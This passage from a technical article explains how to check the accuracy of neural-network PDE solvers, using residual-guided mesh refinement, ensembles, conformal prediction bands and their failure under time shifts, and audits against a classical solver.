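A misleading residual does less harm when it only guides a classical solver. *Physics-Informed Residuals for Adaptive Mesh Refinement in Finite-Difference PDE Solvers* (2026) uses a network's residual to decide where a finite-difference grid needs more points. Poor placement wastes points or leaves a region too coarse, but the finite-difference formulas still compute the final answer.

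### Ensembles and conformal intervals

When the equation is unknown or the residual is uninformative, users often train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. This works only if the networks make different mistakes. If we fitted our three-point stencil to the same wave a hundred times, every copy would have the coefficient 1.188, so the copies would agree on long waves even though all of them were 18.8% off.

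Yen and colleagues tested how well ensembles of 10 or 15 networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights, describe the spread of errors. From each ensemble, they estimated the level that 80% of errors stay below and compared it with the level for all the networks trained on all the data sets. The estimates were usually good for the average error over many test functions. For single test functions on a fairly fine grid, they were more than 10% off in 11% of cases for FNOs and 65% for DeepONets. These estimates used the networks' true errors, calculated from exact solutions. A user at run time sees only the disagreement between networks and will probably get worse estimates. Yen and colleagues recommend varying the training data as well as the starting weights.

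Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to put a band with a stated probability around its next prediction. The user sets aside solved cases not used in training and records the network's error on each. With 99 such cases, the 90th smallest error gives a band that will contain the next true solution with probability at least 90%. This holds however inaccurate the network is, but a less accurate network gives a wider band. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) instead calibrates the ratio of the true error to an estimated error, which allows wider bands where the estimated error is larger.

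The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. A shift in distribution between them breaks this condition. Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all cases, so all the failures may be storm cases.

Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, show that time alone is enough to break exchangeability, because a solution at a later time generally has a different distribution from the solution at the calibration time. For the heat equation with random Gaussian starting states, they prove that for any two different times, some event has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other.

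On a grid, the difference between the calibration data and the data in use is finite but grows with the number of points. In the simplest example given by Stiller and colleagues, the starting values at different points are independent and every value drifts by the same amount. If that drift is a tenth of a standard deviation, an intended coverage of 90% is guaranteed to be only 84% with one grid value, 72% with ten and 38% with a hundred. With a thousand there is no guarantee. The actual coverage can be much higher, and neighbouring values in real data are correlated, so the guarantee falls more slowly. They advise users to calibrate only the region or the few values they care about.

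Giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one restores the coverage guarantee for linear PDEs with Gaussian starting states. When no calibration case is similar enough, the band becomes infinitely wide, so the user at least has a warning. In tests on unstable linear equations and on measurements that included lake temperatures, this was the only method that consistently reached 90% coverage. The guarantee does not hold for nonlinear equations.

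### Falling back on a classical solver

When a check flags a prediction, the user can run the classical solver instead. Suppose a classical solve takes 100 seconds, the network and its check take 2, and the check flags 10% of cases. The average is then 12 seconds per case, so a fiftyfold speed-up becomes about eightfold. Each solve also saves less time, so it takes more solves to break even.

The check can miss errors, so it is worth also running the classical solver on a random sample of unflagged cases. If none of 300 sampled cases has an error above the tolerance, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged cases do. Unlike a held-out test set, the sample comes from the population of cases the solver is actually used on. It can also serve as new calibration data for conformal intervals, as long as that population stays the same.
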